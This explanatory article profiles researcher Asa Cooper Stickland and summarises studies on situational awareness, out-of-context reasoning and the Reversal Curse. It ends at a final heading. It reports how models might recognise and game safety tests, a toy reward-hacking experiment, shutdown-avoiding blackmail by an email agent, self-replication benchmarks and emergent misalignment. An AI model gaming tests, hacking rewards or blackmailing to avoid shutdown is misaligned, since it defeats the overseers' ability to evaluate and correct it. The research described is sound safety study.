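# Asa Cooper Stickland on situational awareness and out-of-context reasoning in language models

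## Asa Cooper Stickland's career and the ideas behind his safety research

Asa Cooper Stickland is a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He works on the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. His safety work has drawn interest largely because of two papers from 2023. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) asked how researchers might predict when a language model will be aware that it is a language model and able to tell a safety test from real use. *The Reversal Curse*, which grew out of the same project, reported an odd gap in what models learn from plain statements of fact.

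Both are group papers. *Taken out of context* has five joint first authors, listed in random order. According to its contribution statement, Meg Tong designed the main set of tests, Owain Evans did most of the writing, and Evans and Daniel Kokotajlo contributed key concepts on situational awareness. Cooper Stickland built the experiment that requires a model to combine facts from two documents, compared different prompt wordings, and drafted the experimental section and the appendix. The paper's definitions and arguments are therefore the group's joint position.

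### Career

Cooper Stickland's CV lists a first-class physics degree from Durham (2013–2017), followed by a master's and a doctorate in data science at the University of Edinburgh, where Iain Murray and Ivan Titov supervised him. During the doctorate he held research internships at Facebook, Naver Labs Europe and Amazon, all on machine translation or multilingual text.

He began moving into safety research before finishing his doctorate. In the summer of 2022 he mentored a project on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for the Swiss Existential Risk Institute. In January 2023 he joined MATS, a programme that pairs people new to alignment research with experienced mentors, and worked with Evans in Berkeley until July. According to MATS's profile of him, both 2023 papers came out of that stay. He then became a postdoctoral researcher with Sam Bowman at New York University,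 where he co-wrote GPQA, a set of 448 very hard science questions meant for research on how people can supervise models that know more than they do. He also led work there on adjusting a model's behaviour after its release.

Cooper Stickland joined the institute in October 2024, according to The Org, a staff directory, and AISI's staff page lists him as a research scientist. On his website, he says he now works on AI control (keeping AI systems safe to use even if they work against their operators) and studies deliberately misaligned models. He also highlights RepliBench (2025), a benchmark of AI agents' ability to copy themselves, on which he is joint first author.

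He has published little outside his technical work, and interviews and recorded talks are hard to find. The main exception is a handful of undated comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. In one, he says he is "pretty skeptical about arguments from optics" and wants people to state their true beliefs rather than a version designed to appeal to the listener. In another, he tentatively suggests that a simple worry about machine learning systems becoming very powerful is an easier message to spread than an argument about the far future. He does not discuss situational awareness in these comments.

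### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a neural network: a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For models of the GPT type, training adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a high probability to whichever token really comes next. The probability of a whole passage of T tokens is then a product of such predictions:

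p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₂ is the second token and the bar means "given". To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the passage, and repeats.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round of training. It uses web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, and it produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. A base model continues documents well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because many documents contain lists of questions.

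Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions paired with good answers, legal documents, or statements of fact that the developer wants the model to absorb. This training changes the model's parameters, and the change persists in every later conversation. An instruction in the prompt leaves the parameters as they were, so it affects the model only while the prompt is present.

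Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule assigns it a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on human judgements, usually through a second model trained to predict them. Developers used this method to turn base models into assistants like ChatGPT.

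Many models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This often improves the answer and gives people something to inspect. Berglund and colleagues did not allow it in their tests because a plan to game a safety test would be much easier for a person monitoring the model to catch if the model had to write it out.

### One model for eight tasks

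Cooper Stickland's first well-known paper, *BERT and PALs* (Cooper Stickland and Murray, 2019), gives a concrete picture of what fine-tuning does to a network, though it has nothing to do with safety. It starts from BERT, a Google model that learned English by filling in blanked-out words. The normal practice was to fine-tune a fresh copy of BERT for each task, so eight tasks required eight full models, which is a lot to store on a phone or to keep for every user of a web service. Cooper Stickland and Murray wanted a single shared model with a small add-on for each task.

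The version of BERT they used has 110 million parameters in a stack of 12 layers. Inside it, each token has a vector h of 768 numbers, and every layer turns these vectors into new ones. It does so partly through attention, which replaces a token's vector with a weighted sum over all the tokens in the text and gives more weight to the ones that match it best. The add-on, a "projected attention layer" or PAL, is a second and much smaller attention step alongside the first:

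1. A matrix shrinks each token's vector from 768 numbers to 204.
2. Attention runs on the shrunken vectors, so that information passes between tokens at low cost.
3. A second matrix expands the result back to 768 numbers.
4. The layer adds this result to its input and to the output of BERT's own attention block, and rescales the sum.

As a formula, with SA for BERT's own block and LN for the rescaling ("layer normalisation"):

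h_new = LN(h + SA(h) + PAL(h))

All eight tasks share SA, and each has its own PAL. If a PAL outputs zero, the formula reduces to the original BERT layer, so the PAL works as a correction to the shared network.

The method needs few extra parameters because the middle size is small. Each task uses the same shrinking and expanding matrices in all 12 layers, and together they have 2 × 768 × 204 parameters, about 313,000. The attention step adds 3 × 204² in each layer, or about 1.5 million across all 12, for a total of roughly 1.8 million per task. With eight tasks, the whole model is 1.13 times the size of BERT, while separate copies would take eight times the size.

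On GLUE, a standard collection of English comprehension tasks, the shared model with PALs averaged 80.4, and the separately fine-tuned models averaged 79.6. The lead comes from a single task, RTE, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another and has only 2,500 training examples. The RTE score rose from 66.4 to 76.0, very likely because the model could draw on a similar task with 392,000 examples. On the other seven tasks, the model with PALs about equalled the separate models or scored slightly lower. A model that shared everything except its final output step scored even higher on RTE, at 76.6, and averaged 79.9 overall. So the gain on RTE came from sharing, and PALs recovered most of the performance that sharing had lost on other tasks. A simpler add-on, with no attention and only a shrinking and an expanding matrix at each layer, did about as well as PALs on the development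 data, and Cooper Stickland and Murray recommended it as an attractive option for its simplicity.

The experiments also showed how easily training on one task can damage another. The largest of the eight datasets is about 158 times the size of the smallest, so sampling tasks in proportion to their size would rarely train the model on the small ones. Cooper Stickland and Murray chose each task with probability proportional to N^α, where N is its number of examples, and lowered α from 1 to 0.2 during training. By the end, the largest task came up fewer than three times as often as the smallest. They needed this schedule partly because they trained all of BERT along with the PALs. Houlsby and colleagues, working at the same time, froze BERT and trained only their add-on modules. This protects what the network already knows, but they needed more added parameters to match separate models. Their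 total was 1.3 times the original size, though they used a larger BERT, so the comparison is loose.

Cooper Stickland's doctoral thesis, *Parameter-efficient Transfer Learning for Pre-trained Transformers* (2022), which Edinburgh's archive issued in October 2024, is about this kind of adaptation. Its second half covers machine translation, where a model needs many more adjustable parameters to do well than it needs to classify English sentences. One chapter describes training separate modules for the source language, the target language and the type of text, then combining them in new ways. For example, a system trained on legal translation only from French to English and from English to German can combine its French, German and legal modules to translate legal French into German better than it otherwise would. Small modules beat full fine-tuning for languages with little training data, but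 did worse for distant pairs such as English and Korean.

In all of this work, the model learns a task from examples. In the 2023 safety research, Berglund and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on written descriptions of a behaviour, without examples, and tested whether the models then showed that behaviour. To explain the worry behind this research, they first had to describe what a model would need to know about itself.

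### What situational awareness means

Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo had already used the term "situational awareness" in writing about the risks of advanced AI. Berglund and colleagues gave it a definition in terms of knowledge. A model is situationally aware if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows in technical detail how developers build models of its kind, from training through testing to release.
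2. It can recognise which of those stages it is in now.
3. Its knowledge on both points is self-locating: it knows that these facts are about itself.

The first condition is demanding, since the authors mean an understanding as good as a human machine learning engineer's. The second requires the model to tell tests from training only where they differ, because a test can be identical to a training exercise, and no model could then tell them apart. Neither condition involves consciousness or feeling. An appendix to the paper restates the definition in terms of testable behaviour.

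The third condition is the least familiar, and the authors explain it with an example in the style of analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about an actor called Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If the story mentions that the actor must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be that actor. He doesn't need to learn anything more about the actor's life to realize this, because all he lacks is the link between the facts and himself.

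A language model could be in the same position. It might learn from the papers and code in its training data how companies test chatbots, and even which answers earn a high safety score. Until the model connects this knowledge to itself, the knowledge is as useless to it as the prescription is to the amnesiac. Once it makes that connection, it can use the knowledge to choose answers that score well.

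Ordinary training might never produce that link. Pretraining supplies plenty of material for the first condition, but it rewards predicting human documents and does not directly reward true statements about the model itself. RLHF does reward such statements, but it is a very small part of training, and Berglund and colleagues doubted that a model picks up much new knowledge there. They still considered it plausible that self-location could emerge from pretraining alone. Their reasoning was that as models grow, they form more detailed internal pictures of the world, including the companies that make language models and the hardware those models run on, and that such a picture is more accurate if it includes the model's own place in the world.

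In 2023 they judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best and failed the second and third conditions. They thought chat systems built on GPT-4 were much further along, but considered this less dangerous than the same awareness arising in pretraining, because it might be easier to control.

The experiments in the paper test whether a model can act on facts from training that the prompt does not mention. The authors thought a model would probably need this narrower ability before it could become situationally aware. The experiments do not measure self-location. A reader pointed out under the authors' LessWrong post, *Paper on measuring situational awareness in LLMs* (2023), that a model can imitate a chatbot it has read about without believing that it is that chatbot, and the authors agreed.

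## Out-of-context reasoning: acting on facts the prompt does not mention

Out-of-context reasoning is using facts learned in training to answer a prompt that does not state them, without writing out any reasoning. Suppose a model's training data includes a paper about a safety test, and someone later gives the model a question from that test without naming it. If what the model learned from the paper changes its answer, it has reasoned out of context. Berglund and colleagues add that recognizing the link between the document and the prompt must require understanding, not just keyword matching.

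Their main example involves a fictitious company, Latent AI, and its chatbot Pangolin. A prompt asks, in English, how Latent AI's assistant would answer a question about today's weather, and the model replies in German that it is sunny. It could have got there in three ways:

- **In-context learning.** The prompt included an instruction to answer in German, and the model followed it.
- **Memorisation.** The training data contained this very question with this German answer, and the model repeated it.
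- **Out-of-context reasoning.** The training data contained "Latent AI makes Pangolin" in one document and "Pangolin answers in German" in another, and no example of Pangolin answering anything.

In the last case the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German. The model has to connect the company to the chatbot, recall what the chatbot does, and do it, all without a chain of thought. Berglund and colleagues therefore relied mainly on prompts that did not invite written reasoning. They checked ten answers for each task and found none in which the model recited the description before answering.

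### Teaching a model by description

The experiments used seven fictitious chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers incorrectly, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's calling code, Kakapo picks out a name from a text, Narwhal labels a text's sentiment, and Quokka answers everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers fine-tuned base models on descriptions of these chatbots, then asked the models how a given chatbot would respond to a new input. The score was the share of correct responses, averaged over the seven tasks.

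In the first attempt, the training set contained 300 identical copies of each description. GPT-3-175B, the largest GPT-3 model, scored at most 6% after fine-tuning, compared with 2% before. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading.

They then tried paraphrase augmentation, because pretraining data states the same fact in many wordings. They had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin") and checked that no rewording gave an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%, and the model beat the untrained model even when paraphrases made up only a tenth of the training set. The experiments do not explain why variety helps.

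A second addition was 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots. A model might learn from these that a chatbot's description predicts its behaviour, and apply this to chatbots it had only read about. The demonstrations had no effect without paraphrases, but with paraphrases the largest GPT-3 model reached about 36%.

All these prompts gave the chatbot's name. Cooper Stickland implemented the harder experiment, in which the prompt uses only an alias, such as "Latent's AI assistant" or the assistant with a 64k context window. Another 200 documents per chatbot linked the name to its aliases without mentioning the task. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored 9%. Accuracy on most tasks stayed near zero, but with one prompt wording GPT-3 models answered in German on most of the test questions. It is hard to see how they could have done so without combining the fact that the alias refers to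 the chatbot with the fact that the chatbot answers in German, although this result comes from only one task and one wording.

Cooper Stickland's prompting tests showed that scores depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt named the chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model scored 42% with the layout used in the training demonstrations, which encourages the model to write a line of reasoning. It scored 37% and 29% with two plain layouts, and 19% with one that looked like Python code. Putting a worked example from another chatbot first cut the Python score to 5%, although it was meant to help. A low score in these experiments can therefore mean that the prompt failed to bring out something the model had learned.

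### Does the ability grow with model size?

Berglund and colleagues wanted a skill that improves steadily with model size, because measuring it in small models could then help predict when larger ones will become situationally aware. They report that accuracy rose with size in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Quokka's task complicates this result because it requires only the same memorised phrase in answer to every question. The table gives the average of their per-task scores with and without that task.

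| Model | All seven tasks | Without the fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 ada (smallest) | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-3 babbage | 13% | 2% |
| GPT-3 curie | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-3 davinci (175B) | 36% | 25% |
| LLaMA-7B | 22% | 13% |
| LLaMA-13B | 23% | 11% |

GPT-3 still improves with size, though almost all of the gain comes from antonyms and calling codes. The two LLaMA models score about the same. In these runs, only LLaMA-7B answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, and it did so 9% of the time.

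Part of the improvement with size among GPT-3 models probably has little to do with recalling training documents. For example, a small model may know that Aardvark gives calling codes but not know the code for Zimbabwe. Smaller models also did worse when the instruction was in the prompt. In a separate test, even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions as well as the largest, but did worse when they had to act on them. The upward trend also appeared with a different set of tasks, so it is not specific to these seven. But the two LLaMA sizes showed no clear difference, so there is only weak evidence that the trend holds for language models in general.

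### Unreliable sources and a hidden reward

Real training data contains false and outdated claims about AI systems, so a model that learns about itself from this data needs a way to choose between sources. In another experiment, two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also showed which description was right. The researchers then asked GPT-3-175B about the other 20. When TechNews had been right 100%, 90% or 75% of the time, the model gave the TechNews description in 98%, 100% and 92% of cases, respectively. When each outlet had been right half the time, it did so in 60% of cases. The model only had to recall the description in this test, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable outlet's description were inconclusive.

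The last experiment was a toy case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward measure in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, and made a control version without the documents about Pangolin. They then trained both by reinforcement learning to write one-sentence film reviews as Pangolin. For a reply y, the reward was

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

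where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and is_german(y) is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. The prompts were in English and did not mention German, so a model was unlikely to find the large bonus by chance.

The control models never discovered the reward for replying in German. They wrote increasingly positive reviews in English, and their reward levelled off at 0.95. The models trained on text about Pangolin averaged 9.16, and after 500 training steps 88% of their replies were in German. Both figures are averages over 50 runs. German replies account for about 8.8 of the 9.16, which leaves under 0.4 for positive sentiment, so these models had largely stopped writing positive reviews.

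The result shows that a description in the training data can lead a model to a flaw in its reward, but not that the model planned to exploit it. No document said that German would earn points, and the prompt named Pangolin. The model only needed some tendency to answer in German as Pangolin, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. After that, the descriptions seemed to matter less. The model even answered in German as other chatbots some of the time, though at a tenth of the rate or less.

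Berglund and colleagues say that these are toy settings and that even near-perfect scores would not show a dangerous form of situational awareness. Their fine-tuning sets were small and uniform compared with pretraining data. This could make the task easier, because there is less to search through, or harder, because the model has less knowledge to connect the facts to. Diluting the set with ordinary web text, up to 80% of the total, lowered accuracy only modestly. The tasks were also familiar. For example, GPT-3 had already seen plenty of German before it was fine-tuned on facts about Pangolin.

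### Inferring what no document states

In the Pangolin experiments, the training data contained every fact the model needed. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) left out the key fact in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337", which stood for Paris, Tokyo or another large city. To make the problem harder, they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one. No single document revealed the labelled city's location, but together the documents were enough to determine it.

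When asked directly, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. They also gave 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. In other tasks, models worked out simple functions from individual input-output pairs, or a coin's bias from individual flips. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt worked much less well, so GPT-3.5 had probably inferred the answer during training rather than when asked. Treutlein and colleagues still call the ability unreliable, and think models of that time were unlikely to show it in cases that matter for safety.

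Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, also used fictitious chatbots, but tested whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. They trained GPT-4o on the chatbots' names and descriptions, then showed it replies typical of one of them. GPT-4o correctly inferred at least one chatbot's name. Training on the descriptions also led GPT-4o to show more of a chatbot's characteristic behaviour when they later trained it towards that behaviour, much as the Pangolin documents had prepared LLaMA-7B for the German bonus.

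The fact that the prompt does not mention can also be the model's own trained behaviour. According to a summary in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the risky option in a series of two-option choices, and some of the models then described themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) gives another of their examples, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code reported that the code it writes is insecure. This is closer to self-locating knowledge than anything in the 2023 experiments, because the model states the fact in the first person. But the knowledge covers only one habit, and a model could have it without knowing how developers test models or whether it is being tested now.

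### Combining two facts without writing the step down

The 9% score for aliases could mean that models cannot combine separately learned facts without writing out their reasoning, or that the experiment tested this poorly. Mikita Balesni and Tomasz Korbak, two co-authors of the 2023 paper, investigated the question with Owain Evans in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", using 30 paraphrases of each question and answer. The models recalled the individual facts and usually combined them correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately, they did no better than chance, even though the training data included 450 solved examples about other people.

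Models could, however, combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also combine two facts when only the first was new. For example, after learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps.

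Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer an explanation based on small eight-layer models trained from scratch on artificial facts. These models could combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had already served as the second step in some training example. If they had seen that fact only on its own, they failed however long they were trained. The lower layers correctly found the middle item, in this case Russ's spouse, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into an output word and did not look up anything further. Passing the data through the same layers twice largely fixed the problem.

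If large models work the same way, this would explain why the model did so poorly in the alias experiment, since "Pangolin answers in German" was a new fact that it had to use as a second step. It would also mean that the experiment understated the risk, because a model would get most of the facts it needs to game a safety test from pretraining, where it may have used them in many combinations.

Newer models are much better at using facts the prompt does not mention. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions like which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-step questions and 3.9% of three-step questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60% and 34%. For Gemini's scores, the question was followed by a string of numbers counting to 300, which adds no information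 but gives the model more room to compute. Without it, Gemini got 46% and 18%. All the models he tested were at or near chance with four steps. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning mode, so he counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but he says there is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

### Documents about AI that change a model's conduct

The Pangolin experiments taught models harmless quirks. If the same process works on a larger scale, what people write about AI could affect how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned option and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown.

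A model trained on ordinary web data chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. When documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training data, the rate fell to 9%. The researchers had written those documents around the test scenarios, so the results on 1,503 questions without matching documents are better evidence. On these, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after the models were later trained as assistants. When a prompt asked them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

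The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the matched questions, which is close to chance for two options, and left it at 40% on the others. After both models had assistant training, the one trained on these documents did better than the ordinary one. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31% on the matched questions and 22% on the rest. These results come from small models choosing between two written options, which is different from taking an action.

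Anthropic tried the idea on its own, much more capable models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acting as an email agent would blackmail someone after learning that the person was about to shut it down and finding compromising information about them. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

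Two of their observations concern self-locating knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned a good deal about Claude but did not fully treat it as information about themselves.

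Documents also seem to offer little protection against later training that encourages bad behaviour. In some experiments, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or reward hacking, has made it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good character because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. The documents did not stop reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues also found that their pretraining documents failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

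## The Reversal Curse: why learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A"

Facts that a model absorbs in training have a direction. After fine-tuning on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space", a model may correctly say who Tereshkova was and still fail to name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave this failure its name and a strict definition. Take a model trained on texts in which a name n comes before a description d, and let n′ be some other name picked at random. The claim is that, on average,

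P(n | d) ≤ P(n′ | d)

This is stronger than saying that the model often gets the reversed question wrong. If training had created even a weak link from the description to the name, the model would give the right name a slightly higher probability than a wrong one.

The Reversal Curse affects facts that a model has only in its parameters, not facts stated in the prompt. When the prompt contained the statement and three worked examples, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it correctly every time in seven of eight tests, and 97% of the time in the eighth.

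According to the paper's contribution statement, Cooper Stickland and Mikita Balesni discovered the effect while working on *Taken out of context*. They also designed and built the first version of the experiment on reversed instructions. Lukas Berglund designed and ran the experiments on celebrities.

### The three experiments

For the main experiment, Berglund and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate fictitious celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The training set had 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 in both orders in separate documents. This last group was meant to show the model that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on this set and tested it with questions worded differently from the training data.

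When the question followed the trained order, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions and the right description for 50.0% of names. The second figure is lower partly because the scoring required an exact match, which is harder with a long description. When the order was reversed, the model gave the right description for 0.1% of names and the right name for 0.0% of descriptions. The researchers also compared the probabilities of the correct name and a random one on reversed questions. Across 12 fine-tuning runs on models of four sizes, they found no significant difference, and in 11 of the runs the correct name was slightly less probable.

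The experiment on instructions is closer to the chatbot work, because the model has to act on what it read. Berglund and colleagues trained some Llama-1 models on statements like "Answer [question] with [answer]" and others on statements like "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the 1,100 question-answer pairs, the models also saw the question followed by its answer. On the other 100, models trained on question-first statements scored above 80%, and models trained on answer-first statements scored below 7%. Berglund and colleagues attribute the answer-first models' few correct answers to chance, since an answer that suits the question will sometimes be the right one.

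They also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people, without any fine-tuning. It correctly named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

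This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. They suspect that few texts mention the parent before the celebrity. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, although Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, showed the same kind of gap. The 33% covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the selection favoured the easier direction.

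Nothing the researchers tried removed the effect. They used larger models, a second model family and many training settings. Paraphrase augmentation, which had made the chatbot experiments work, did not help, and neither did training on the examples in both orders. They also rewrote facts as questions and answers, enlarged the celebrity set to 40,000 documents, and tried prompt tuning, which trains a short artificial prefix and leaves the model itself unchanged. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a setup they did not think of might still remove the effect.

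Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, independently found the same failure in models they trained from scratch, which helps answer the worry that fine-tuning on a few invented sentences is unlike real pretraining. The models trained on biographies of 100,000 invented people, and each biography began with the person's name. They also trained on questions about half of these people, then had to name the other half from details such as a birth date and birthplace. Accuracy was virtually zero whatever the model size or training method, unless the training text put the details before the name.

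Grosse and colleagues (2023), whose work Berglund and colleagues summarise, studied this with influence functions, which estimate how much one training example changes a model's output. In models with up to 52 billion parameters, texts with A before B increased the model's chance of producing B after A far more than texts with B before A did. The same held for translation from English to Mandarin. These estimates rely on several approximations, but they cover ordinary pretraining and both real and invented facts.

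### Why the order of words matters

Berglund and colleagues only sketch a possible cause. Training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters to make B more probable after A. This may change the model's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. It would make sense to change the representation of B as well, but each update depends only on the model's prediction of B from A, not on whether it could later produce A from B.

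Hanlin Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved this for a simplified one-layer model. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A, so the probability of the forward answer approaches one while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

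Jeon and colleagues wanted to explain why masked diffusion models have much less trouble. These models learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In a one-layer version, the word B supports the answer A at a blank by the amount

α · Y(A, B)

where Y(A, B) measures how strongly B points to A, wherever B stands, and α is the attention that the blank pays to B. Training on "[blank] is B" raises Y(A, B). The reversed question "B is [blank]" draws on the same number, with a different α. Jeon and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated, so what the model learned in one can carry over to the other. A left-to-right model that reads "A is B" never has to predict A from B, so it gets no such training.

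In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) found a setting in which left-to-right models do learn to reverse facts. They gave each person and relation its own symbol instead of a name spelled out in tokens. They trained the models on facts about some people in both directions and facts about others in only one. On the missing directions, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure where 1 means the right answer always ranks first.

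The reversal curse returned when Wang and Sun gave the people two-token names. They conjecture that a transformer represents a person differently when reading the name than when producing it, and does not connect the two representations. They also suspect that learning about one person interferes with what the model stores about others with similar names. On this account, next-word prediction is only part of the problem, since the same training objective worked when each person had one fixed symbol.

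### A failure of logic or of recall?

Berglund and colleagues describe the Reversal Curse as a basic failure of logical deduction, because "A is B" implies "B is A" when "is" means identity. But they note that language models learn to predict what people write, so a model might have drawn the inference and still not express it. They do consider it established that models fail to learn from a common pattern. Texts that state a fact in one order often state it in the other too, and a good learner would pick up on this.

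*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that small GPT-2-style models failed at reversal because of the order of the names. The paper also tested another explanation. "B is A" is often not a valid reversal, since "Tom is Mary's son" becomes "Mary is Tom's mother", and a model might fail because it has not learned how "son" and "mother" relate. The researchers trained the models from scratch on invented families. After a text such as "A is the father of B", they asked who the son of A is. The answer was not stated in any text, so the model had to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but A still came before B. Accuracy exceeded 95% under good training conditions. When the question gave B and asked for A, accuracy was far lower, and it was just as low for relations like "friend", which have no separate inverse to learn.

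Multiple-choice tests seem to show that models learn more than they can recall. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several chat models on the same invented celebrities, then compared their answers to open questions with their answers to questions that listed four options. The table gives the results for LLaMA2-13B. Scores on the open questions measure overlap with the correct wording, and random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would give 25%.

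| Training text | Open: name to description | Open: description to name | Options: name to description | Options: description to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 95.6 | 2.2 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Description first | 5.7 | 91.0 | 25.5 | 27.8 |

A model trained on text that put the name before the description almost never produced the name when given the description, yet it picked the name from a list 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model has learned the equivalence but is poor at recall in the reverse direction.

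A less generous reading is that, with the options in view, the model can start from each name and recall its description in the trained direction, so it needs no link from description to name. Lin and colleagues' other results fit this reading well. When they asked LLaMA2-13B to write down the relevant fact before choosing a name, the fact began with a name about 95% of the time. A model trained on facts that put the description first cannot recall anything from a name, which would explain why it fell to chance even on questions it could answer when given no options.

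A replication at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the celebrity data and compared the probabilities it gave to four names that were not listed in the prompt. It almost never ranked the correct name first, because it always gave higher probabilities to names that had been answers in training. With the whole training set in the prompt, the same model was nearly perfect.

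Lampinen and colleagues also found that testing on isolated facts makes the effect look more absolute than it is. They built a network of facts about 110 categories, replacing the real words with invented ones, and found that fine-tuning alone gave better than chance results on reversals. They attribute this to related facts from which a model can infer the reversal. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read "eagles have wings", which by itself suggests that eagles are birds. Real training data is full of such connections, which were missing from the data about invented celebrities.

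The wording of the question explains much less. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt could raise GPT-4's score on questions about celebrities' parents, but their fine-tuned models failed across ten wordings. A test of 13 newer models, described below, found no significant effect of wording.

Psychologists have often found that people, too, find backward recall harder than forward recall, and most of us recite the alphabet more slowly backwards. But Berglund and colleagues know of no case in which people do as badly as GPT-3, which showed no sign of having learned the reversed fact. Reciting a memorised sequence backwards is also a different task from reversing a single statement. A fair comparison would teach people invented facts in one order and question them in the other.

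### What is left of it in current models

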